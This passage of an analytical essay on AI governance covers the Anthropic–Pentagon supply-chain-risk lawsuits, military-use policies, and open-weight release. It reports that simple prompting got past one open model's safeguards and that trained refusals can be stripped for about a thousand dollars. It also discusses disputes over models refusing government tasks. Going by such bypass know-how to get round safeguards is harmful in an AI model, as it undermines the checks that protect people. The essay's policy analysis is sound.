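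A customer this powerful can withdraw its own business and also threaten the developer's sales to others. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic about the measures. The company estimated that the measures could cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. As Anthropic (2026) explained in a brief, Hegseth had made two designations under different statutes, and challenges to one of them could go only to the D.C. Circuit.

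On 26 March, Lin blocked the president's order, the ban on contractors and one of the designations. Her injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully changing suppliers. According to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*, the government then removed the labels and took steps to let its employees and contractors continue using Claude.

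On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reported that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war.

### Why the two courts disagreed

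On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Actions under review | The president's order, the ban on contractors, and a designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | A designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
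| Who can pose a supply chain risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotaging, maliciously adding functions to or otherwise subverting a system | Also extracting data from a product or otherwise manipulating it |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice to Anthropic | The government should have given it beforehand | Prompt notice and a chance to respond afterwards were enough |
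| Result | Anthropic won on most claims | The Pentagon may exclude Claude from its supply chain |

Much of the difference comes from the statutes. Congress passed section 3252 because it feared attacks on military computer systems, and the Pentagon's instructions described the danger as sabotage by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements". A company that openly asks for a contract term does not fit this description well.

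Section 4713, from a 2018 law, is broader. The D.C. Circuit majority held that Anthropic met the section's definition because the company builds restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. According to Bot Mutiny, the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute.

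The disagreement over free speech does not stem from the statutes. The government can refuse to buy a product, but it may not punish a supplier for criticising it. Lin noted that the Pentagon had worked under the restrictions for two years and that nobody there had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. Michael then wrote a memorandum that cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the higher risk. Lin concluded that the government had not shown it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in private.

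The D.C. Circuit majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had acted because of the rejected contract term. There is some support for both this explanation and retaliation for the advocacy. The 9 January memorandum shows that the Pentagon wanted the term from every supplier, regardless of what Anthropic said in public. But wanting the term does not explain why contractors had to end unrelated business with the company. The measures before Lin were therefore easier to see as punishment than an exclusion from the Pentagon's own systems would be.

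The judges also considered different stages of a model's life cycle. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Lin found that it could not, because a deployed model does not change by itself and Anthropic cannot access the Pentagon's systems to alter it or shut it down. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect.

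The D.C. Circuit majority was more concerned about the next version, which Anthropic would train. It wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". This is a good point, because a military that never updates its models will fall behind. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it, and Lin found nothing in the government's record explaining why that testing would not be enough. Tests can miss a restriction that appears only in unusual situations, but this is true for every developer's models.

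### Judge Henderson's dissent

Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Judge Karen Henderson had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May. In her dissent, she argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it. Since the statute lists it after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she thought it should cover only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress did not mean to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

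Henderson also considered the supplier that would replace Anthropic. It would know that refusing the secretary's terms could lead to the same designation, so the ruling would weaken restrictions at companies that had no part in the case.

The text gives the majority some support, because the same list includes "extract data", which someone can do without malice. The developer's good intentions also don't help a unit whose software refuses an urgent task. But if trained refusals count as manipulation, the definition could cover any developer whose model declines anything. The secretary would still have to find that exclusion was necessary and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The majority accepted a "clean break" on this point without requiring him to examine each use of Claude, so these conditions may not restrain a future secretary much.

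Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's statements point to different threats. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (CCIA, 2026) warns that the decision leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk. CCIA is a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court.

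On 13 October Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, before either the same three judges or the full court. In its petition, it argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably hear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government may also appeal against Lin's ruling, as Axios expected in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*.

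Even if Anthropic won the lawsuits outright, the Pentagon would not have to accept the company's restrictions. Lin wrote that the department is free to choose its AI supplier. The lawsuits concern how far a government may go in punishing a company that refuses its terms.

### What the other developers agreed to

Michael said that by June 2026 the Pentagon had finished about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic. According to MeriTalk, he added that OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini were going onto classified networks with little disruption. He had an interest in making the change look easy, but the Pentagon clearly had other suppliers.

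OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. It said the agreement allowed use for all lawful purposes but included protections against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei used the phrase "safety theater" to dismiss the safeguards that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on. His company had just lost the business to OpenAI, so the memo is not independent evidence that the safeguards were weak.

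Some independent evidence comes from more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the documents cover the July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, along with later amendments. All four companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes that ranged from logistics to "warfighting", and their agreements provide for a two-way exchange of information with the military. Anthropic's refusal was narrow, since it had accepted a great deal of military work.

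The documents are heavily redacted. They include one contract for OpenAI's work on classified networks, but the government had not yet released the equivalent papers for the other companies, so the documents cannot show whether Google and xAI obtained restrictions of their own on those networks.

One version of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates". Both parties deny that the signed contract included this wording. OpenAI says it rejected the wording in an earlier draft and the Pentagon agreed to remove it.

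Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, gives reasons to doubt this. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none it received is marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Both sides had also signed a paper on 6 February agreeing to some version of the amendment. It is therefore uncertain what OpenAI signed, but by OpenAI's own account, the Pentagon asked for the wording.

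Customers can have ordinary reasons to want fewer refusals. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. A model that will not discuss dangerous diseases is of limited use to an agency that works to control them. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem.

The request would nonetheless affect a different safeguard from the one in the Anthropic dispute. "Any lawful use" removes restrictions from the contract, while "minimal refusal rates" would weaken those the developer trains into the model. If a customer obtained both, the developer would have little left to stop a use it objected to.

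The government has also begun to write requirements for how models behave. In October 2026 the Pentagon issued contract templates to implement Trump's order that federal agencies buy only models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the order forbids developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In the templates, the Pentagon asks suppliers for documents showing that they comply. A large customer can thus use the same contracts to remove a developer's restrictions and add its own.

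### How developers changed their own rules

Three other developers had relaxed their rules on military use before the Anthropic dispute began, and none of them had faced a threat like Hegseth's.

OpenAI's usage policy prohibited military and warfare uses until January 2024, when the company removed this general ban but continued to forbid using its services to develop weapons or harm people. It said some national security work, such as cybersecurity, fitted its mission. Eighteen months later it had the Pentagon agreement described above, and its models have since moved onto classified networks.

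Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models under a licence that forbids military use. In November 2024 it made an exception for US government agencies working on national security and for their contractors, and soon extended it to some allied countries. The general ban remained in the policy for Llama 4, released in April 2025, so it still applied to ordinary users after Meta had exempted the customers most likely to use the models for military purposes.

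Google had made its promise after employees protested in 2018 against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. It published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. In February 2025 Google removed the list. Its revised principles refer more generally to human oversight, international law and human rights, and let it decide case by case. Deploying Gemini on the Pentagon's classified networks would have been harder to reconcile with the old list, at least if the military used it for weapons or surveillance.

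Google's executives argued that democracies should lead in AI development and that companies should work with governments that share their values. This is a serious reason to relax a ban on military work. A ban on all such work would also prohibit defending hospitals from hackers or planning disaster relief deliveries, and its main effect may be that less careful companies do the work instead.

But these changes also show that a usage policy does little to bind the company that wrote it. Each developer could rewrite its policy without the consent of anyone who had relied on it. Anthropic also followed the general trend towards looser restrictions. It relaxed its policy for national security customers and then offered to drop all but two of the remaining restrictions.

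### One refusal among several suppliers

A customer who can choose among suppliers needs only one to agree. Suppose four companies could each provide a suitable model, and each has an 80% chance of refusing a certain use. If they decide independently, the chance that all four refuse is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The customer has about a 59% chance of finding a willing supplier, compared with 20% with only one company to ask.

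However, companies watch what happens to each other, and punishing one can make the rest more willing to agree, as Henderson warned. Pressure from employees can have the opposite effect. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and a company whose staff might leave over a contract has a reason to be careful about what it signs.

Anthropic's refusal still had some effect. It kept Anthropic's model out of a contract without the two restrictions, forced the Pentagon to spend months changing suppliers, and made a private negotiation public. Such a refusal might delay a harmful project until an election or a court ruling, but the delay is likely to be short when the customer can turn to OpenAI and Google.

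A supplier has more bargaining power if its product is hard to replace. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a powerful new model, Mythos, and offered it for defensive cybersecurity work. Senior White House officials discussed working with the company, and Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use the model. Parts of the government evidently still wanted Anthropic's technology, even as the Pentagon defended its decision to exclude the company.

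Being hard to replace also carries a risk for a developer, because a government that cannot find a substitute has more reason to force it to comply. Hegseth threatened to do this by invoking the Defense Production Act. He did not carry out the threat, so no court has decided whether the act could force a developer to provide a model without its usual restrictions.

No published evidence shows that the Pentagon has used a model from one of Anthropic's rivals for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. It may never do so, and existing law or OpenAI's terms may prevent some of these uses. Anthropic's restrictions cannot prevent them, because they apply only to Anthropic's models. If Congress banned these uses, the ban would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from.

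## What happens to restrictions once a model's weights are released?

Anthropic's restrictions applied only to its own models, but the company could refuse to supply the next version of Claude without those restrictions. A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer refuse anyone access to that model. Hosted access and a copy installed on the customer's own network are two common arrangements between publishing a model and keeping it secret.

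| Form of release | Who can change the model? | Who can see how people use it? | Can the developer withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Anyone with a copy | Whoever runs the copy | No, it can only stop offering the download |
| Hosted access | The developer | The developer or its cloud partner | Yes, at once |
| Copy on the customer's network | The developer makes new versions, and the customer decides whether to install them | The customer | Only through the contract, or by withholding new versions |
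| No release | The developer | The developer | Nobody outside has access |

Claude Gov was close to an installed copy, since Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used it or shut it down.

Hosted access also lets a developer correct its mistakes. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that OpenAI could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month.

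An organisation that runs its own copy of a model has to do its own logging, monitoring and policy enforcement, as eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* notes. If the pension town ran its own copy, the hostile council would be responsible for detecting its own misuse.

### What open-weight licences forbid

A developer can attach conditions to the weights it publishes. In 2024 Meta's Llama terms prohibited military use, espionage, weapons development and content meant to promote violence, as Pomfret and Pang reported in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024). Services with more than 700 million users needed a separate licence.

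*Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2024) analysed 265 documents that developers had published with their models. The documents mostly described ethical problems and restricted certain uses, but gave few concrete suggestions for reducing the risks.

Some licences forbid almost nothing. The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released its GLM-5.3 model in 2026 under the MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. This licence lets people use and alter the model for any purpose if they keep the copyright notice. By contrast, Meta has rules for how Llama can be used, and some open-source advocates say it isn't truly open source for that reason, GZERO Media reports.

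Normally only the company that owns the rights can enforce a licence. A congregation member whom the council had traced using Llama would not be a party to Meta's terms and probably could not sue over them. Meta itself would have to learn of the misuse, identify the user, find a court with power over that user and decide that suing was worth the cost. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, warns that people can rename an adapted model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. This makes it difficult even to discover the misuse.

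No well-known lawsuit has tested whether a court would enforce a ban on particular uses of open weights. Such a ban may still influence companies with lawyers and a reputation to protect, but it is unlikely to restrain a foreign army.

### Llama and the Chinese military

In June 2024, six researchers from three Chinese institutions published a paper about a military model called ChatBIT. Two of the institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers had further trained an early 13-billion-parameter version of Llama on 100,000 records of military dialogue. They wanted it to gather and process intelligence and help commanders make decisions.

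This was a capture by copying, because Meta's terms excluded military use and Meta had no part in the project. ChatBIT's importance is much less certain. The paper reported that it outperformed some models that were roughly 90% as capable as ChatGPT-4, but did not explain how the researchers had measured this or say whether ChatBIT was in use. Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called the training data "a drop in the ocean". Meta had an interest in playing the project down, but the dataset was small.

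Pomfret and Pang found two other examples. Researchers at a state-owned aircraft manufacturer described using Llama 2 to train strategies for electronic warfare. Another paper described using Llama for "intelligence policing", which meant processing large amounts of data to help police make decisions. Policing is closer than electronic warfare to the uses that made population registers dangerous.

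When Reuters published these findings in November 2024, Meta replied that any use by the PLA was "unauthorized" and against its policy, but it doesn't appear to have sued anyone. Meta also argued that one outdated American model was irrelevant when China was investing more than $1 trillion in technology, according to Fortune (2024). The chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee took the episode as a reason for export controls.

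In the same month, Meta made an exception that allowed US government agencies to do military work. The PLA had no such permission, but it could download the same weights.

### How well safeguards survive in released weights

Developers protect a hosted model partly with software around it, such as filters that block dangerous requests. When CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, measured the full abilities of American closed models, it used versions with these safeguards switched off, unlike the public versions. A developer can publish similar filters alongside open weights, but the user decides whether to run them.

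Trained refusals travel with every copy of the weights, but they can be removed. In its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, CAISI (2026) wrote that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist manipulation through prompts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a similar point but adds that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove them. Safeguards can therefore still prevent casual misuse, but they offer much less protection against a government or criminal group with a strong reason to remove them.

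Removing the restrictions is also cheap, and a ministry could easily afford it. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost for GLM-5.3 at a few thousand dollars of computing, and *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts it at about $1,200.

Researchers have tried to train safeguards that are harder to remove. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes this work as promising but not yet robust, and says nobody has demonstrated several newer ideas on the most advanced models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which looks for a middle way between open and closed release, also says these methods are at an early stage.

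Casper and colleagues think enough further training can undo the safeguards in any model, so these methods can only make removal more expensive. This could still be worthwhile if the cost rose from a thousand dollars to several million, since fewer people could then afford it.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

The best-tested way to make a released model harder to misuse is to keep dangerous knowledge out of its training data. This is like leaving people's congregations out of a pension register so that it is harder for someone to use the register later to identify them by religion.

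O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (short pieces of text). They wanted the models not to learn about biological weapons. Their filter could work in two stages:

1. A program searched each document for terms associated with dangerous biology. It kept documents with fewer than two such terms, which were more than 90% of the total.
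2. A small language model read the remaining documents and removed those it judged dangerous, while keeping ordinary biology.

The researchers used both stages only for the final part of one model's training. Elsewhere they removed every document the first stage caught, about 8% to 9% of the total. Running both stages used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

To test the result, the researchers used multiple-choice biology questions that experts had written as a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. Some questions were too easy to guess. Always choosing the longest of the four options would have scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder test, in which a model had to judge each answer without seeing the others.

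The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder test, and their general knowledge did not noticeably suffer. The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing material, using up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens of related scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier safeguards.

These results warrant caution. The models were small and weaker than other open models of their size, and multiple-choice questions measure knowledge better than the ability to build anything. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not much training, but they think the harder part for an attacker would be assembling accurate text on a dangerous subject, which takes expert help. The filtered models could also still use dangerous facts supplied with the question.

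Later evidence is mixed. In their review, Casper and colleagues report other successes with filtering out biological knowledge, but also a study that found one version of this filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. They suspect that the details of the filtering matter, and complain that developers publish too little about their filters to compare them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also reports the more than tenfold improvement, but this appears to be the *Deep Ignorance* result rather than independent confirmation.

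The method works best for precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents. It has done little to stop models from producing toxic text or trying to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these are general tendencies a model can pick up without any particular set of facts.

Filtering training data is poorly suited to preventing surveillance for the same reason. To guess each writer's congregation from ten years of complaints, a model needs general language ability, a little information about local surnames and churches, and the ability to compare documents. These skills don't come from a small set of texts that developers could remove, and a model without them could not draft the council's letters. The council would also supply the complaints itself, and a filtered model can still use facts the user provides.

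Hacking falls between weapons knowledge and surveillance. Some of the knowledge is specialised, but an engineer fixing a flaw often has to understand how someone could exploit it. Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an open problem.

### Theft and distillation

A developer can also lose control of a model it never meant to publish. Someone who steals the weights can use them as freely as someone who downloads an open model. In early 2023 Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly. Meta asked websites to take down material that helped people get the weights, but it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

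Theft can also involve the knowledge needed to build AI. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Such secrets are not a finished model that someone could simply run.

*Distillation* can transfer some of a strong model's abilities without anyone taking its weights. A developer sends the model many questions, collects the answers, and trains another model to produce similar ones. The new model's owner then decides which safeguards it has.

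On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. MeriTalk names the companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens in millions of interactions with American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, since at least late 2024.

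China's foreign ministry called the claims "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). According to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the commerce ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers around the world use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry also threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

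The ministry is right that distillation is a normal technique, which a company can use to make a smaller and cheaper version of its own model. But that does not answer the complaint that the six companies copied other people's models without permission. The House Homeland Security Committee says that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect the answers, which would be hard to explain as ordinary use.

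It is also unclear how much the copying contributed. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic, which published its own figures, measured the role of distillation in China's AI sector as a whole. Billions of tokens is a large amount of text, but the six companies also have their own researchers, data and computers.

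Distillation weakens the protection hosted access is supposed to give. In an April 2026 memo, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that distillation lets foreign developers deliberately strip out security features, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. ASIS also describes a congressional finding that Chinese users kept access through resellers and other intermediaries after American companies tightened their controls. If a developer that has distilled a model then publishes its own model's weights, anyone can use whatever abilities it copied.

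### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find flaws in software and build working attacks on its own. The company gave the model only to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing, because it expected other developers to reach similar abilities soon and wanted defenders to have a head start. These organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis by Anthropic researchers (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

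On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic could take this intermediate step because Fable 5 stayed on computers that the company or its partners controlled. If the safeguards had blocked too little, Anthropic could have tightened them for every customer.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and later published its weights. The company had acknowledged that the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and had held back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

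Fasano and colleagues compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, and Vonk gives the main figures. On a test of building complete attacks from known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On a second test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. In simulated misuse, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but did not work against Claude models with their safeguards on.

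Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had already defended its decision to restrict Mythos Preview, so it had reasons to present GLM-5.3 as dangerous. But CAISI also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks. The security firm Irregular reported that the model completed 3 of 13 complex simulated attacks at least once, a record for an open model, though it trailed the leading closed models (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

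Anthropic's restriction therefore gave defenders about five months before a comparable model became freely available. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* similarly puts two earlier open models 4 to 7 months behind closed ones. Through most of 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months.

A five-month delay is useful if people use it to fix software. It would help little against mass surveillance, because the congregation cannot change its surnames or its past complaints before the council gets a better model.

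### The case for open release

A model that only a few companies can run is vulnerable to whoever gains control of those companies. A government could seize their computers, order them to refuse certain customers, or make them change how the model answers. Hegseth's threat to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act shows that governments consider such measures. If a report by Cyber Security News is right, American export controls have already suspended foreigners' access to Mythos and Fable.

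Suppose three companies host the only models with a certain ability, and each has a 10% chance of being captured by a hostile principal in the next ten years. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one company is captured is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, and the chance that all three are captured is 0.1³, or 0.1%. But if the companies could only be captured together, for example by one government, both chances would be 10%. Publishing the weights makes it practically certain that some hostile people will have the ability, but very hard for any of them to be the only ones who have it.

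The first of these effects matters more for weapons, because a single hostile user may be enough to cause a disaster. The second matters more if the danger is a ruler who decides what everyone else may ask an AI, or who alone has a model that can plan and write software.

Persecution is a difficult case for the argument. The hostile council does not need a monopoly on the model to find the congregation, and having the same model does not in itself make the congregation harder to find. Its members could use their copy to learn what the council might infer about them, or to rewrite what they post, but these benefits are small compared with what the council gains from a model that nobody can take away.

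Open weights also let outsiders check a model, whereas researchers studying a hosted model can usually examine only what the developer lets them see. Casper and colleagues note that the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 allowed independent safety research on a system close to the most advanced ones. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models so that others could test the safeguards.

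Open weights also help defenders. eWeek notes that a security team can run an open model on code or reports that must not leave its own network, and Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help people secure their systems. A hospital or a small country might also prefer an open model because nobody can take it away, raise its price or quietly change it, which is the reason Vonk gives for running models at home.

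Customers can also weaken the safeguards of some hosted models when the developer lets them train their own versions, so *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open weights would miss the real problem. But the developer of a hosted model can inspect the training data, refuse the job and close the account, and it can do none of these things once the weights are public.

Even when the weights are free, users with more money can do more with them. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, so running it takes expensive equipment, and a government can afford to run many more copies than a group of dissidents. People who rely on open models also need someone to keep publishing new ones. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that some Chinese developers now make large commercial users negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign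 access to its most advanced models. If new releases stopped, existing copies would keep working but would gradually fall behind newer models.

Open models have also been used in crimes. The committee cites public reports that someone breached several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October 2026 with an open-source hacking tool that used a DeepSeek model. The attacker might have succeeded with another tool, and the committee is hostile to Chinese technology. But its first group of recommendations is about building an American alternative, and it complains that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight model. It evidently sees value in open weights and objects mainly to who is publishing them.

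Casper and colleagues suggest that developers release a model in stages, starting with partial access and watching for unexpected uses before deciding whether to publish the weights. Z.ai's two-week delay was a brief version of this. A longer trial would give the developer more time to find problems while it can still withdraw the model, but a patient adversary could behave well until the weights are released.

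## Which arrangements could outlast a change of control?

A new principal can often remove a restriction, even though a developer cannot take back published weights. The pension town's next council can repeal the old council's rule, and a company's new owner can rewrite its usage policy. How well a restriction protects people after a change of control depends on who can undo it, how quickly and easily they could do so, and who would notice. The table gives rough answers for eight kinds of arrangement.

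| Arrangement | Who can undo it? | How fast, and at what cost? | Who would notice? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving something out | Anyone able to build the missing part | Months for a register, perhaps days with a good AI model | People asked for new data, if anyone asks them | In use and tested, as with the Dutch register |
| Deletion dates and triggers | Whoever holds the data before the deadline | Minutes, by making a copy | Possibly nobody | In use, with little evidence from takeovers |
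| Several key holders | Enough holders acting together | As long as it takes to persuade or force them | The holders who refuse | In use for internet security, mostly proposed for AI models |
| Terms that bind successors | The parties, or an owner who finds a way round | Months or years, with legal costs | Whoever has the right to sue | In use and tested at Ben & Jerry's |
| Mission guardians in a company | Shareholders, regulators or staff, depending on the design | Days to years | Investors and the press | In use and tested at OpenAI |
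| Hardware licences | The issuer, or someone who breaks the lock | Unknown, probably expensive | The issuer, if the chip has to report | Parts in use, the whole proposed |
| Independent logs and audits | Whoever runs the system | At once, by cutting the connection | The auditor | In use, but seldom with power to stop anything |
| Trained refusals | Anyone who can retrain the model | Days, and about a thousand dollars for some open models | Nobody outside | In use; law-following AI is a proposal |

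### Building less and deleting sooner

Limits on what gets built could outlast a change of control, because a new principal who wants a missing capability has to build it, which takes time and usually involves people who may object. The US military instead sought broad biometric coverage in Afghanistan. Human Rights Watch quotes a guide for commanders saying that everyone living in an operational area "should be identified and fully biometrically enrolled". It also cites a book by the journalist Annie Jacobsen, which says that in 2020 the Pentagon was aiming to cover 80% of Afghans. A database limited to suspected attackers and job applicants would have met the stated purpose, and the Taliban could not have searched it for everyone else.

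This safeguard is weaker where a model can infer what the builders left out, though inference still costs money and produces mistakes.

Some data is needed only for a while. A deletion rule can require someone to delete the data, or it can have the system delete the data automatically unless someone acts to keep it. Automatic deletion is safer when a government is collapsing, because the person responsible for deleting the data may already have fled. A fast method is to store the data only in encrypted form and erase the key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable. Any copy that someone has already decrypted or printed can still be read.

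A principal who takes control before the deadline can copy the data or suspend the deadline. The period therefore has to be short, and the person who renews it should be beyond the new principal's reach.

Deletion can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Seltzer and Anderson describe how statisticians supplied evidence to the international tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda. An agency that deletes its files may destroy the proof that a family lived in a village before an army drove the residents out. Keeping an encrypted copy abroad preserves the evidence, but someone has to protect that copy.

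### Dividing the keys

Access can depend on several people agreeing. Since 1979 cryptographers have known how to split a key into five shares so that any three unlock a system but any two reveal nothing about the key. The organisation that coordinates internet names has a similar rule, which requires at least three of seven key holders to take part when it signs the keys that protect the naming system.

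Suppose a government wants to misuse a model that needs three of five approvals, and each holder gives in to pressure with an independent chance of 20%. The chance that at least three give in is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

or about 6%. The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five holders give in. Now suppose all five live under one government, which has a 20% chance of being able to compel them all together and otherwise compels none. Misuse then has a 20% chance, as it would with a single key.

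| Arrangement | Chance of misuse |
|---|---|
| One holder | 20% |
| Three of five, all independent | 5.8% |
| Five of nine, all independent | 2.0% |
| Three of five, with two holders under one government | 10.4% |
| Three of five, with three or more under one government | 20% |
| Five of nine, all under one government | 20% |

The independence of the key holders matters more than the number of keys. If three of the five holders live under the same government, moving one of them abroad roughly halves the risk, while adding four more in the same country does not reduce it.

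Holders under different governments can still be subject to the same influence. They may have the same employer, rely on the same donor, or believe the same forged report of an emergency. An organisation that wants independent holders has to look for such links, and it may not find them all.

Requiring more approvals also makes legitimate use harder. If each holder is unreachable 10% of the time, an urgent request will be blocked less than 1% of the time when three of five holders must approve it, but 41% of the time when all five must. With delays that frequent, someone will soon propose a way around the rule.

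Keys also protect a system only until it is opened. If three holders approve one search and the operator can then copy the whole database, the operator no longer needs any holder's approval for later searches. The holders should approve each search, or each day's searches, and the operator should not control the machine that runs them.

### Terms that bind the next owner

A contract normally binds only the people who sign it. When TTAM bought 23andMe, it promised not to pass on the genetic data unless the next owner accepted TTAM's privacy policies, so each future sale will need a new promise.

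Land law has a stronger tool, which lets an American farmer give a conservation charity a permanent right to prevent building on a field. The restriction is entered in the public land records and binds later buyers, and the charity can sue any who break it. This works because the field can't be moved, buyers check the records, and someone other than the owner has the right and a reason to sue. Models and databases have no equally settled arrangement, and a court may be unable to enforce a restriction against a buyer in another country.

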